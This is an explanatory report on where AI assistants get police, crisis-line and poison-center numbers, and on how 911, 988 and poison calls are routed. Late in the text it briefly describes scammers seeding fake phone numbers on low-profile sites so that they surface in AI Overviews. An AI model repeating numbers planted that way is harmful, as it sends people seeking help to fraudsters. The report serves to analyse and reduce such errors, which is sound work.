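# How AI assistants should answer requests for police, crisis and poison lines

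## What people ask for and where the assistant's answer comes from

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to look up phone numbers, as they do with search engines. Some of those numbers are for the police, a suicide line or a poison center, and the person may need to dial within minutes. Whether the assistant gives the right number depends partly on where it got the number and partly on facts about the person that the question often leaves out.

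The right answer to "What number do I call for the police?" depends on where the police are needed and whether anyone is in danger. In Billings, Montana, it is 911 if someone is in danger and 406-657-8200 if not, according to the Billings Police Department. In London, the numbers are 999 and 101, according to the Mayor of London's website. But 911 is the wrong answer for a woman in Ohio who asks because her brother is in danger in Oregon and can't call for himself. Her call would reach an answering point (the local center that picks up emergency calls) in Ohio. With few exceptions, these calls can't be transferred to another town, city or state, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* on the federal site 911.gov. She needs the ten-digit number of the police where her brother is. *Can You Call 9-1-1 For a Family Member Out of State?*, from NCT9-1-1, a regional 911 body in north Texas, describes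 a similar case in which a woman in Dallas heard glass shatter and a man shout while on the phone with her aunt in Washington state.

So the same eight words have at least five correct answers. They also don't show whether anyone is in danger, and people are bad at judging that. BBC News reports in *'Is that the police? There's a spider in my room'* that London's Metropolitan Police took 2.2 million emergency calls in a year and counted only 15% as needing an immediate dispatch. An assistant can give a Londoner both 999 and 101, and briefly say when to use each, in one extra line. Giving only 999 will add to the non-urgent calls, and giving only 101 will fail anyone who is in danger.

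### Five kinds of request

For an assistant, what matters most about a request is whether one national number serves everybody or whether thousands of local numbers do.

- The emergency number where the person is. One short number covers a whole country: 911 in the United States, 112 in the European Union, 999 or 112 in the United Kingdom. Thousands of answering points stand behind 911, but the phone network chooses among them, so the assistant needs only the country.
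- Help for someone elsewhere. Inside the United States no short number does this, and the answer is one of thousands of local ten-digit numbers. Across borders it is an ordinary international number, such as the +44 20 7230 1212 that a British police message on Neighbourhood Alert gives for callers outside the UK.
- A non-emergency line, the ordinary number for reaching police or dispatchers when nobody is in danger. Britain has one, 101. The United States has thousands. In Bozeman, the next sizable city west of Billings, the police and the county sheriff each have their own, according to Gallatin County's *When should I call the non-emergency number?*
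- A crisis line, for people in suicidal or emotional crisis. Many countries have one well-known number or service. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, lists 988 for the United States and Canada, Samaritans for the UK and Life Link for Japan.
- A poison center, whose specialists advise on exposure to harmful substances. One US number, 1-800-222-1222, connects callers to their local center at any hour, according to America's Poison Centers' *Get Poison Help*.

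Three of the five therefore have a national answer in the United States, which rarely changes, and an assistant can give it without knowing the person's town. The other two vary by place, and the federal government publishes no open list of them. The 911.gov page tells people who want a non-emergency line to put the town, county and state into a search engine, and adds that one of the first few results "will generally be the correct one."

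A person who asks an assistant for a number can fail to reach the right service in two ways. A wrong referral is an answer whose number does not reach the right service for that person and place. *Billings police*, a report by the local station KTVQ, describes Google's AI Overview (the machine-written summary above its search results) giving a dead number and then an orthodontist's office for the Billings non-emergency line. A misrouted call is a correctly dialed call that the phone network delivers to the wrong center, such as the one across a county line. The caller may not be able to tell which has happened, but better data behind the assistant can prevent only wrong referrals. If an assistant tells the woman in Ohio to dial 911 and she reaches a dispatcher in Ohio, that is a wrong referral, because the network routed her call correctly.

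### Four sources of an answer

The phone numbers in an assistant's reply can come from the model's memory, the open web, a maintained directory, or text supplied by the product. A single reply often mixes these sources.

Model memory is what a model can state from its training alone. Training adjusts the model to predict text, and 911 appears in so much text that a model will almost always reproduce it. The Billings non-emergency line appears in very little, but the model can produce a ten-digit number just as fluently. It has no stored record to check the digits against, so the likely error is a plausible area code followed by somebody else's number. Memory also goes out of date. The National Eating Disorders Association ran a help line for more than 20 years, and nearly 70,000 people used it in a single year before the association decided to end it, as KFF Health News reported in *What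 Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?* Web pages from those two decades recommend the line, and presumably far fewer pages mention that it closed.

Web retrieval means searching the open web at the time of the question and composing an answer from the pages found. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* sets out the steps:

1. ChatGPT starts a search when a question would benefit from current information, or when the user selects search.
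2. It typically rewrites the question as one or more queries. A rough location can enter here, so that a request for restaurants "near me" becomes a query about San Francisco.
3. It sends the queries to a search provider, reviews what comes back, and may send narrower ones.
4. It writes an answer, which may carry links to the pages.

Each step can fail on its own. The rewritten query can name the wrong town, or the search can rank a low-quality directory above the city's own site. The model can also copy the wrong number from the right page. For example, the Yellowstone County Sheriff's Office, which covers the area around Billings, lists numbers for its administration and civil division next to its non-emergency lines.

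An assistant can read an official page correctly and still give the wrong number, because official pages sometimes conflict. The Billings police page gives 406-657-8200 for non-emergencies and lists 406-657-8460 under the department's contact details, next to weekday hours of eight to five. The City of Billings' *Online Reporting FAQs*, on the same website, gives 406-657-8460 for non-emergencies. An assistant that copied the FAQ accurately and linked to it might send someone at midnight to a desk that opens at eight. OpenAI warns that search results can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect and advises users to open the cited source. That is sensible advice for most questions, but it is hard to follow for someone who needs a dispatcher.

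An assistant can take a number from a maintained directory, which is a list of services that a named body checks and updates. The main example is ThroughLine, which keeps a directory of helplines in more than 170 countries and supplies it to OpenAI and Anthropic. Software looks up the person's country or region and copies the entry, so the model doesn't have to recall the number. A directory can still fall out of date between checks, and it will return an accurate entry for the wrong country if the location is wrong.

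Coverage is the larger problem, at least for police numbers. ThroughLine lists helplines, not police dispatchers. A list of ten-digit numbers for about 6,000 US call centers exists, but an earlier version of 911.gov's *Frequently Asked Questions* offered it to organizations with national call centers, such as suicide lines and poison control, and warned of limited access "for security reasons" and a possible charge. An ordinary assistant therefore probably can't read the directory that would best serve the woman in Ohio.

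Finally, the product can add fixed text or a banner. In Claude's consumer app, a detection system separate from the model that writes the reply shows a banner with crisis lines when a conversation seems to touch on suicide, self-harm or distress. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that ThroughLine's directory supplies the lines for the user's location, and that the banner does not reappear for about two hours. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes a similar message, headed "Help is available" or "Just checking in". What the user types can trigger it, and so can a page open in OpenAI's Atlas browser.

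A banner can help only if its detector triggers it. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes a 2026 study of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, in which alerts that should have pointed people to 988 appeared inconsistently. Because the detector and the model work separately, the banner could also list a different line from the reply beneath it. These banners respond to signs of distress, so they are unlikely to help someone who calmly asks for a poison center.

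Much of this depends on how a person reaches the model. App access means using it through its maker's own product. API access means using it through the programming interface that other companies build on, where the app's instructions and tools may be missing. Anthropic's *System Prompts*, which publishes the standing instructions for Claude in its apps, notes that updates to them do not apply to the API. Someone who talks to Claude inside another company's product may therefore get an answer from model memory only, unless that company has added search or a directory.

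### How an assistant gets a location

An assistant needs a location to find a number through web retrieval or a directory. It can get the location from the user's words, the device, the network address or, with less justification, the language of the question.

A place that the user names is the best of these, and OpenAI and Google both suggest adding one when local results are wrong. But a named place can still be too broad. "Billings" does not settle who should take the report, because the city's FAQ refers incidents outside the city limits to the sheriff or joint dispatch, and incidents on an interstate to the Montana Highway Patrol. An old statement can also mislead. If a user once told ChatGPT that they live in San Francisco, that saved memory may shape a search they make while visiting Chicago.

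A phone can usually report its precise position if its owner allows it. ChatGPT leaves precise location sharing off by default. Google uses the phone's position if the user has given permission, but google.com may reuse the position from the person's last visit to return results quickly. It keeps that position for up to six hours, which is long enough for a traveler to land in another country. Google also uses saved home and work addresses and areas the person has searched for before.

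Without permission to use the device's location, an assistant has to rely mostly on the IP address, the number that an internet provider assigns to a connection. Commercial databases match these addresses to places, but less accurately for smaller areas. *IP geolocation accuracy*, from MaxMind, which sells such a database, puts accuracy above 99% for the country, especially when VPNs are excluded, 55% to 80% for the state or province, and 20% to 75% for the city. For US addresses, MaxMind's *Geolocation accuracy* estimates about 80% for the state and 66% for the city, counting a location within 50 kilometers as correct.

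IP geolocation is much less accurate for phones on mobile networks. *Lost in the Prefix* (2026), by Syed Tauhidun Nabi and colleagues at Virginia Tech, checked four widely used databases against 37,302 observations with known positions in 175 countries. Nabi's summary of the results, *Why IP Geolocation Can't Be Trusted for Mobile Networks*, gives a median error of 3 to 16 kilometers on fixed lines and 179 to 207 kilometers on mobile networks, which is about the distance between Billings and Bozeman. The mobile errors are large because carriers put many subscribers behind one shared address and the databases assign a single location to a whole block of addresses, so switching to another database doesn't help. In Africa more than two-thirds of the observations were off by over 100 kilometers, and in Asia more than half were.

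Errors in estimating location from a network address matter little for national numbers, because the country is nearly always right. They matter a great deal for non-emergency lines, and an assistant that relies on a phone's network address without saying so will often pick the wrong town. The country can be wrong when someone uses a VPN, a service that relays a person's traffic through a server somewhere else. A Londoner whose VPN server is in New York appears to be in New York, and may get 911 and 988. Some people also switch the location signal off. Anthropic's *Does Claude use my location?* explains that Claude may use the network address to estimate a city or region for web searches, and that users can disable this. Other products pass on very little to begin with. DuckDuckGo lists the date, the time zone and a preferred system of units as the basic details its Duck.ai service sends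 to the model's maker, though it can share a city too.

The language of a question is the weakest signal of which country the user is in, yet models behave as if it were a good one. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, asked seven models 60 short questions about matters such as taxes and unemployment insurance, in English and in Mandarin, without naming a country. When told to give a single answer, the models assumed US rules in 74.5% of replies to English questions and China's rules in 53.3% of replies to Chinese questions. Without that instruction, they more often compared countries or stayed general. Wang and Suresh did not test phone numbers, but a person who wants a number to dial is asking for a single answer, so the results with the instruction are probably the closer comparison. On this pattern, someone in Billings who asks in Mandarin for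 the police number could get 110, the police number in China.

Wang and Suresh recommend that an assistant without a location either ask for it or state which country its answer covers, though they concede that frequent questions burden the user. Giving a location also means giving up some privacy. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), an interview study, reports that child-safety experts wanted chatbots to offer young people local help instead of generic lists, but some pointed out that this requires the user's location. How much these drawbacks matter depends on the request. Someone in danger should not have to answer a question first, and "in the United States, dial 911" states which country it covers without delay. For a non-emergency line, asking "which town?" takes a few seconds and is probably the only dependable way to get the number right. The question matters most for the woman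 in Ohio, because every signal from her phone indicates the wrong state.

There are three main views on where the assistant should get the number. One is that it should search the live web every time, because local numbers change and no open list covers them all. Another is that it should give only numbers from maintained directories, and no number if the directory has none, because a wrong number can do more harm than a missing one. The third is that the source should depend on the kind of request, with checked entries for national services and a search of official pages for local ones.

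## How 911, 988 and poison calls reach the right center

How much an assistant needs to know about a person's location depends on how the phone network routes the call. For 911, the network does nearly all the routing, so people in Billings and Bozeman reach different answering points without having to know which one. The United States had 5,748 answering points in early 2024, according to *Location-Based Routing for Wireless 911 Calls* (2024), an order from the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US phone carriers. The order changed how mobile carriers must choose among those answering points, because the old method sent millions of calls a year to the wrong one.

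### From the phone to the answering point

When the first 911 call went through in 1968, phones stayed in one place, so the phone company knew where each call came from. A mobile call can come from anywhere, and for decades carriers used the position of the cell tower as a stand-in for the caller's. The FCC's *Facilitating Implementation of Next Generation 911 Services (NG911)* (2026) describes the older network that still carries many of these calls. On it, a mobile call goes through roughly these steps:

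1. The phone connects to a tower within range.
2. The carrier notes which tower picked up the call first and uses that tower's location to decide which answering point is nearest.
3. The carrier passes the call to a selective router, a switch that collects 911 calls for an area. The router compares the location it receives with a table of the areas that local answering points serve.
4. The router sends the call, the phone number and the location on to the chosen answering point, typically over lines reserved for 911.
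5. The call taker checks the location and callback number against a database and sends help.

Many places are now replacing the selective router with an internet-based system called Next Generation 911, which can send the phone's location with the call and use it to route the call. Between March 2025 and June 2026, local and state 911 authorities made more than 190 requests for carriers to begin the first phase of that change. The requests cover more than 2,200 answering points in all or part of 28 states, so a large share of the country is still moving from the old system to the new one.

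The second step is the weak point in the older method. A tower's signal can cross county lines, so a tower in Northern Virginia can pick up a call from Washington, DC, and the carrier will send it to Virginia. The FCC counts this as a misrouted call even though all the equipment has worked as designed. ATIS, a standards body for the phone industry, found that such calls cluster along the boundaries between answering points, where many answering points are close together, around large bodies of water and in narrow strips of territory.

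ATIS estimated that tower-based routing misrouted 12% of mobile 911 calls on average. State and local authorities reported about 158 million mobile 911 calls in 2022, so 12% would be nearly 19 million. NENA, an association of 911 professionals, estimated 23 million misrouted calls a year. Rates vary a lot from place to place. In Palm Beach County, Florida, one 911 technology company estimated a rate of at least 11% overall and 20% to 50% along the boundaries. The police in Fayetteville, Arkansas, told the FCC that roughly 30% or more of the 911 calls they received belonged to a neighboring jurisdiction.

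Misrouting usually delays a call by about a minute, though that figure is anecdotal. One network operator told the FCC that setting up and completing a transfer takes 15 to 90 seconds. The OUC, which runs the 911 center in Washington, DC, says its call takers can transfer a call, along with the caller's number and location, in two or three seconds by pressing one button. Both can be true, because the first call taker also has to work out that the caller is somewhere else, and the second has to pick up.

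The FCC estimated that better routing would save 13,837 lives a year if it cut response times by one minute. I would treat that as a rough indication of scale, since the one-minute figure is anecdotal. In one case, Shanell Anderson died after driving into a pond in Georgia near a county line, where a tower in the wrong county picked up her call. *Why 911 can't always find you when you call* (Komando, 2026) reports that she gave her cross streets six times to a dispatcher whose map didn't show them, and that rescuers took 20 minutes. In Denver in 2022, a stray bullet killed Ma Kaing outside her home. According to local news reports that the FCC cites, four calls from her family and neighbors went to a neighboring answering point, and three of the callers hung up after minutes on hold.

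### Routing by the phone's own position

Carriers kept routing calls by tower because locating the phone itself took too long. By 2022, most phones could use satellite signals, nearby Wi-Fi networks and other sensors to find their position quickly enough for routing. Location-based routing, which the FCC's order requires on 4G, 5G and later networks, uses that position to choose the answering point.

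The phone's position must reach the carrier's network by the time the carrier routes the call, and there must be at least a 90% chance that the caller is within 165 meters of that position. If either condition isn't met, the carrier must use the best information it has. That could be a less precise position from the phone, or the center of the area that the tower's antenna covers, which is close to the old method.

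Before the order, carriers set their own thresholds. AT&T used the same 165 meters and could route more than 80% of its mobile 911 calls by location. Verizon allowed 200 meters and T-Mobile 300. A looser threshold lets carriers route more calls by location, but a bigger circle is more likely to cross a county line. Even a 165-meter circle sometimes will, so a caller who lives on a boundary road can still reach the wrong county's 911 center.

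If a fifth of the 158 million calls fell back on towers, and towers misrouted 12% of those, nearly 4 million calls a year would still reach the wrong center. This rough estimate may be too high, since the fallback can use an imprecise position from the phone instead of the tower's. Komando lists basements, concrete high-rises and rural valleys as places where a phone may not get a fix in time. Wi-Fi calling has a separate problem, because the carrier keeps an emergency address on file and 911 may receive the old address if the customer has moved.

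The order also evened out differences between carriers. AT&T had finished its rollout in June 2022. By December 2023, T-Mobile had reached 1,591 answering points and Verizon 414. Two people on the same corner could reach different centers because they used different carriers. The three nationwide carriers had to switch over everywhere by November 13, 2024, and smaller carriers by May 13, 2026.

It is not clear whether all the smaller carriers met their May 13 deadline. Most have probably switched to location-based routing, but it isn't safe to assume that all have. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still gave the May 13 date in August 2026, so the FCC had not moved it. The rule does let a carrier and an answering point agree on a later date, as long as they don't use such agreements to delay indefinitely. On July 12, Komando wrote that the smaller carriers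 had come online in May, but cited no source. Carriers had until that day to certify that they complied and to report how they had routed a month of live calls in certain test areas. The FCC counted only 59 affected carriers, large and small, in its supporting statement for *Location-Based Routing for Wireless 911 Calls* (2024), so the certifications should eventually show whether all of them complied.

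These requirements don't cover ordinary text messages to 911. The FCC put off a decision on them, partly because the industry had no technical standard for routing them by location, although the big carriers already routed some texts that way. The requirements do cover real-time text, in which the recipient sees each character as the sender types it. An assistant that suggests texting 911 also has to account for answering points that can't receive texts.

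### Why 988 sees less than 911

The 988 line originally routed calls by the caller's phone number, a cruder method than 911's use of cell towers. Each call went to a toll-free number, and the system then used the caller's area code and exchange (the first six digits of a US phone number) to choose one of more than 200 crisis centers. This worked for landlines, but someone who moved from Virginia to California and kept the same mobile number would reach a center in Virginia.

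The organization that administers 988 estimates that 80% of its calls come from mobile phones, according to the FCC's *Implementation of the National Suicide Hotline Act of 2018* (2024). The FCC's 2025 follow-up order of the same name cites a 2016 Pew Research Center estimate that about 10% of US adults had a mobile number from a state they didn't live in.

A misrouted 988 call does less harm than a misrouted 911 call, because a counselor in Virginia can still listen to and support a caller in California. But the counselor may not know which clinics near the caller are taking patients or whether a mobile crisis team could visit. Distance may also discourage people from calling. In a June 2024 poll by the National Alliance on Mental Illness, 52% of people said they would be more likely to use 988 if it connected them to a local or in-state center.

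Georouting directs 988 calls by the phone's approximate location instead of its area code. The carrier estimates the location from the cell network, widens it to a larger area such as a county, and passes that area to 988's routing system, which picks the center. The FCC required georouting for calls in October 2024. Nationwide carriers had until January 13, 2025, to comply, and by July 2025 the FCC reported that they had. Smaller carriers have until December 14, 2026, so some of their customers may still reach a center by area code.

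The FCC didn't adopt the equivalent rule for texts until July 2025, and its deadlines run from October 16 of that year. Nationwide carriers have 18 months, until April 2027, and all other covered providers have 36 months, until October 2028. Some carriers may finish early because the industry was already working on a solution. Until a carrier makes the change, a student from Virginia who texts 988 from a college in California will probably reach a Virginia center, while the same student calling on a nationwide carrier should reach a California one. An assistant can't tell which routing method the carrier uses, but it can suggest that the person mention their town if they want help nearby.

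The rule deliberately keeps the caller's location imprecise by forbidding carriers from passing on the phone's exact position or identifying the tower that handled the call. Mental health groups argued that people in crisis might avoid 988 if calling revealed their exact location. They also pointed out that 988 callers may not want police or an ambulance to come to them, as 911 callers generally expect.

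A 988 counselor therefore doesn't receive the caller's street or building with the call. A counselor who thinks the caller's life is in danger has to ask for the address or get it some other way. In its 2025 order, the FCC acknowledges that some commenters objected because a location based on cell towers is too coarse for sending emergency services, but it decided that privacy mattered more. That seems reasonable for a line whose main service is conversation, though it's hard to know how many people sharing a precise location would frighten away or how many it would save.

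Someone in immediate danger who may not be able to give an address is better off with 911, because a mobile 911 call normally gives the caller's location, while a 988 call gives only a general area. 988 routes calls by the phone's location, so a woman in Ohio who calls about her brother in Oregon will reach a center chosen for Ohio. The counselor can still advise her but will probably know little about services near him.

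### Poison centers

The toll-free US Poison Help number, 1-800-222-1222, has traditionally routed calls as 988 first did, connecting callers to a regional center based on their area code and exchange. The FCC's georouting orders cover only 988, so the Californian with a Virginia number may still reach a poison specialist in Virginia.

That hardly matters for most calls, because the effects of swallowing a household cleaner are the same in both states. It matters more if the person needs a hospital, and then the specialist can ask where they are.

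In France, callers have to choose which poison center to call. Each regional center has its own phone number and covers its own set of regions. An assistant that knows only that someone is in France can't be sure which number to give, and a phone's network address could easily suggest the wrong region. A person in Marseille who reaches the Paris center will probably still get sound advice, so giving the wrong center's number is much less dangerous than giving a number that doesn't work.

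Britain's specialist poisons service advises health professionals. Members of the public in England, Scotland and Wales call 111, the health service's line for urgent problems that aren't life-threatening, so an assistant shouldn't look for a British equivalent of the Poison Help number.

In Britain, an operator first answers the 999 or 112 call, asks which service the caller needs and connects them to the appropriate control room. The number 112 also works in every European Union member state, but each state organizes its own answering points.

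### When the emergency is somewhere else

All of this routing depends on the phone making the call, so it can't help when the emergency is somewhere else. Locating the phone more accurately only makes it more certain that the woman in Ohio will reach a dispatcher in Ohio.

That dispatcher probably can't transfer her. A selective router holds a table of local answering points, and there is no obvious reason for one in Ohio to list a county in Oregon. Call takers transfer misrouted calls all the time, but mostly to neighboring centers. NENA estimates that transfers take more than 200,000 hours of their time a year.

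Next Generation 911 should eventually make long-distance transfers easier, but in June 2026 the FCC found that seamless transfers across jurisdictional boundaries were still the exception. It cited a few early projects, including an interstate backup system that Fairfax County, Virginia, announced in February 2025. The FCC decided it was too soon to set technical standards and instead gave the companies that run these networks 18 months to report what they have done to connect them.

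For now, she needs a ten-digit number for the police where her brother is. *Frequently Asked Questions* on 911.gov suggests looking on the local agency's website. There is a national list, but to get it she would have to contact federal staff, who would refer her to the organization responsible, and that would take too long in an emergency. Most police departments and sheriff's offices have a ten-digit number that reaches the emergency dispatch center, according to NCT9-1-1. An assistant has to find that number among any others on the agency's site.

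The OUC warns that when someone dials a ten-digit number instead of 911, call takers don't get the caller's location and can't transfer the call with one button. The missing location isn't a problem for the woman in Ohio, because hers would only mislead the dispatcher. An assistant should tell her to have her brother's address ready.

When the user is the one in danger, an assistant should give 911 instead of the local dispatch center's ten-digit number, even if it believes the user is in Billings and has the correct number for that center. A call to the ten-digit number doesn't provide the caller's location automatically, as 911 does. If the assistant has the wrong town, the call will also go to the wrong dispatch center, whereas 911 routes it by the caller's location.

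The assistant's knowledge of location therefore matters most for numbers that the phone network doesn't route by location. If it gives someone in Billings the non-emergency number for Bozeman, the call will go to Bozeman.

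## The case for answering from the live web

The phone network can't correct a wrong non-emergency number, so the assistant's source matters a lot. There are four main claims for always searching the live web: a police agency's own page is the primary source for its number, numbers change, the web covers places and services that no open list does, and a link lets the person check the answer.

The federal advice to use a search engine, in *Frequently Asked Questions* on 911.gov, also supports answering from the live web. The suggested search is "emergency communications center non-emergency number" plus the place. The assurance about the first few results appears in two answers, one about getting a copy of a 911 recording and one about correcting an address. A third answer, about test calls, repeats the search advice without the assurance. All three include a request not to call 911 to get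 the number.

That was still the wording in August 2026. *Frequently Asked Questions* is dated March 8, 2023, but a September 2024 copy with the same date describes the national list of call centers differently, so somebody has edited the page since. The search advice is identical in both copies, so it probably predates the wide launch of Google's AI Overviews in 2024, and nobody seems to have reconsidered it since. The page gives no figures for how often the first few results are right.

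### The agency's own page

Each police department or dispatch center sets its own number, so its website is the natural place to look. NCT9-1-1's *What's the Difference Between 911 and Your Police Department's 10-Digit Number?* links to a list for its own part of Texas and refers everyone else to the website of their local police or sheriff. E-Comm, a 911 service in British Columbia, offers a search tool for local non-emergency numbers. The United States has no complete public list of these numbers, so an assistant that doesn't search will often have only what its model learned in training.

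An agency can also post a correction on its own site immediately. In October 2025, Deschutes County 9-1-1 (2025) in Oregon posted a notice that 541-693-6911 reaches a dispatcher at any hour, after online searches had sent callers to office lines that nobody monitors at night. An assistant that searches the web can find that notice as soon as the search engine has indexed it, while a directory won't reflect it until the next time it is checked.

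The main objection is that official sites contradict themselves. The City of Billings, for example, gives different non-emergency numbers on two pages. But a directory's editors would start from the same two pages. They could phone the department and ask, which is a real advantage, but they would still be relying on the department's word.

### Fresh pages and stale answers

There is strong evidence that search beats memory for facts that have changed. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, such as which club a soccer player belongs to. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly. With search, Luna and six open-weight setups were right 86% to 95% of the time when they gave an answer. A recently changed police number is the same sort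 of fact, though fewer web pages will mention it.

However, a model that searches doesn't necessarily read what it finds. In 54% of the cases where Luna searched with its normal tool, it opened no page and relied on the snippets in the search results. In the controlled tests, answers from snippets alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. When asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal, Luna searched PayPal's own site, got 18 results, opened none of them and said yes, citing an old article on the site. Someone else had taken the job five months earlier. An assistant could make the same mistake with a police department that keeps old news releases online.

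Most of this looks fixable. The open-weight model gemma-4-31b endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims about sports when it had to find the right page itself, but none when researchers put the page in the prompt. The smallest model, qwen3-8b, improved less, from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49. So a product that fetches the department's contact page and gives it to a capable model should do better than one that only lets the model search.

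An assistant probably doesn't need many searches to find the right number. *Look It Up* (2025) found that one precise search offered a good balance of accuracy and cost for stable facts, and that repeated searches added little for fast-changing ones. Phone numbers change rarely enough to count as stable.

These experiments support searching over relying on memory, and by extension over a directory that nobody has updated for years, but none of them compared the web with a directory. A directory whose editors check every entry each month could well be more up to date than a page on a town's website that nobody maintains.

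### Small towns, other languages and junk

A directory covers only what its editors have added, while a search engine can find the sheriff's page for a county of 2,000 people, in whatever language the county publishes it. The web's reach shows in *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*, in which Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) put 12,165 Chinese-language yes-or-no questions from real search logs to three search engines, three AI Overviews and three models working from memory. When the systems gave a definite answer, they were about equally accurate, at 73% to 79%. But the search engines gave definite answers to more than 83% of the questions, and the model Qwen-Max to only 43%.

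If non-answers count as failures, the search engines got 62% to 72% right, the AI Overviews 56% to 61%, and the models alone 34% to 55%. This scoring favors the web because it treats "I don't know" as no better than a wrong answer. People who prefer directories would reject it for phone numbers, since a wrong number may leave someone waiting for a callback when they might otherwise have kept looking.

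Searching the whole web also turns up many poor sources. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) asked ten models with search 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange forums. Only 17.5% of the models' citations went to official institutions, while 29.2% went to blogs and social media. Google's AI summaries draw on a wider range of sites than its ordinary results do. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), the five most common sites supplied 20% of the summaries' citations, compared with 47% of the links on the first page of results.

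The web's range helps an assistant find an obscure sheriff's office, but it also helps scammers. According to Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026), scammers probably get fake company numbers into AI Overviews by posting them on several low-profile sites. The best reply is that an assistant can trust some sites more than others, and for police numbers it can ignore nearly all of the web.

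### Whether anyone opens the link

People seem to check AI answers less often than they say they do. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a US survey from May 2025 in which about 75% of those who answered the question said they checked at least some of the time. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports that 900 US adults, tracked for a month, clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. Checking is harder on phones, where a small screen may show no sources until the user taps "Show more."

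*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that 327 of 3,481 AI Overviews on medical questions cited no source for the reader to open, and that citations were less common for riskier questions.

Links make people somewhat more careful. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions with an AI's answers. When a wrong answer came with no explanation, 78% of people accepted it if it had no links and 68% if it had three. But 189 of the 308 never clicked a link, even though they weren't dealing with an emergency. Someone watching a neighbor's fence come down is more likely to dial the number without checking the source.

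A link can still help if the assistant checks it before answering. Walters and colleagues looked at 33 citations attached to out-of-date answers, and in 27 cases the cited page contradicted the answer. A person or a program that opened the page could have caught the mistake. A link also helps after a mistake, because a police department that starts getting complaints can see which page the bad number came from and ask for a correction.

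So the fourth claim is weak if it means that the caller will check, and much stronger if it means that the assistant can.

### From a list of results to one number

The federal advice depends on a person reading a list of results and choosing one. "One of the first few" may be right, and the list helps the person work out which, because each result shows the name of the agency and the site it comes from. Someone looking for the police in Long Branch, New Jersey, can see that a result is for West Long Branch, the town next door, and skip it.

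An answer that shows only one number leaves all of this out. The problem is older than AI summaries. Search Engine Roundtable's *Police Sergeant* (2015) describes how Google answered a search for the Long Branch police number with West Long Branch's. A model can also make up a number, whereas a person copying one from a list of results can only choose the wrong one. AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results* describes a private citizen in Salem, Oregon, who got calls meant for the police, apparently because a model had made up the number.

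The assistant may not have read the results that the federal page refers to. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that generative search engines retrieve substantially different pages from traditional ones. Even if the first few ordinary results for Billings are usually right, that is little evidence that a summary written from other pages will be.

It's less clear how much the neighboring results help. Liu and colleagues simulated a lazy user, who takes the first definite answer in the results, and a diligent one, who goes with the majority of the first three. When the true answer was yes, the lazy user was right over 88% of the time and the diligent user over 91%. When it was no, accuracy stayed at roughly 32% to 45%, presumably because the results often shared the same mistake. But a person who wants the police can look for the police department's own site instead of relying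 on a majority of results. The agency's name is therefore probably the most important thing that a bare number leaves out.

### Restricting the search to official sites

An assistant can restore some of what is missing by searching only official sites, which is easiest where the domain name proves who runs the site. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) built a list of 1,397 trusted domains for Japan, including the endings go.jp for national government and lg.jp for local government. The registry gives these two endings only to verified bodies.

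The .gov ending does a similar job in the United States, but a filter that accepted only .gov would drop NCT9-1-1, which uses .org. Somebody would have to keep a list of approved sites to cover such agencies. That list should be easier to maintain than a directory of phone numbers, because it wouldn't need editing when an agency changed its number.

There seems to be no published test of this on phone numbers, and the nearest evidence comes from medicine. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that checks each claim in an answer against official heart guidelines and rewrites the ones that fail. The first drafts contained 284 false claims, and after checking, 32 of 1,920 answers still had a genuine error. That is roughly a tenfold drop, but in 15 cases the checker rejected a correct claim and the rewrite made it wrong.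 Withholding a doubtful phone number would be safer than letting the model rewrite the digits.

An assistant can cite an official source and still misreport it. Seo and colleagues found that GPT-5 drew 42% of its citations from official institutions, far above the average, yet 42% of its citations misrepresented the source. Claude Haiku misrepresented only 12% but relied much more on blogs. The forum questions were harder than looking up a number, and another model did the grading, so these error rates probably don't apply to phone number lookups. But choosing a good page and reporting it accurately are evidently separate skills, and a domain filter helps only with the first. A filter also wouldn't have prevented the PayPal mistake, or the one in Long Branch if the neighboring department's site was on the approved list.

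### Quoting the number with its page

Phone numbers are unusually easy to check, because software can compare the digits in an answer with those on the source page and withhold the answer if they don't match. This check would stop any number that doesn't appear on a web page, which was apparently the case with the number in Salem.

The assistant should also copy the agency's name and the label next to the number. Both Billings numbers would pass a digit check, but only the surrounding text shows that one is listed with office hours. "Billings Police Department, non-emergency, 406-657-8200" takes a second longer to read than the number alone, but it lets someone who wanted the sheriff notice the mistake without opening a link.

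### Requiring two sources to agree

Requiring sources to agree can work very well against tampering. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) tested a rule that AI agents installing software must stop and escalate if independent records disagree about where a package comes from. In a simulated attack that swapped in a malicious source, a system using the rule accepted none of 450 swaps, while one that trusted the main registry accepted them all.

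It is hard to find sources that are really independent. In the same work, 32% of a sample of 300 Python packages seemed to have three separate sources but really had two, and both depended on GitHub. Web pages have this problem too. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that several retrieved copies may derive from one article. If scammers post the same phone number on five obscure sites, a simple count will show five sources that agree.

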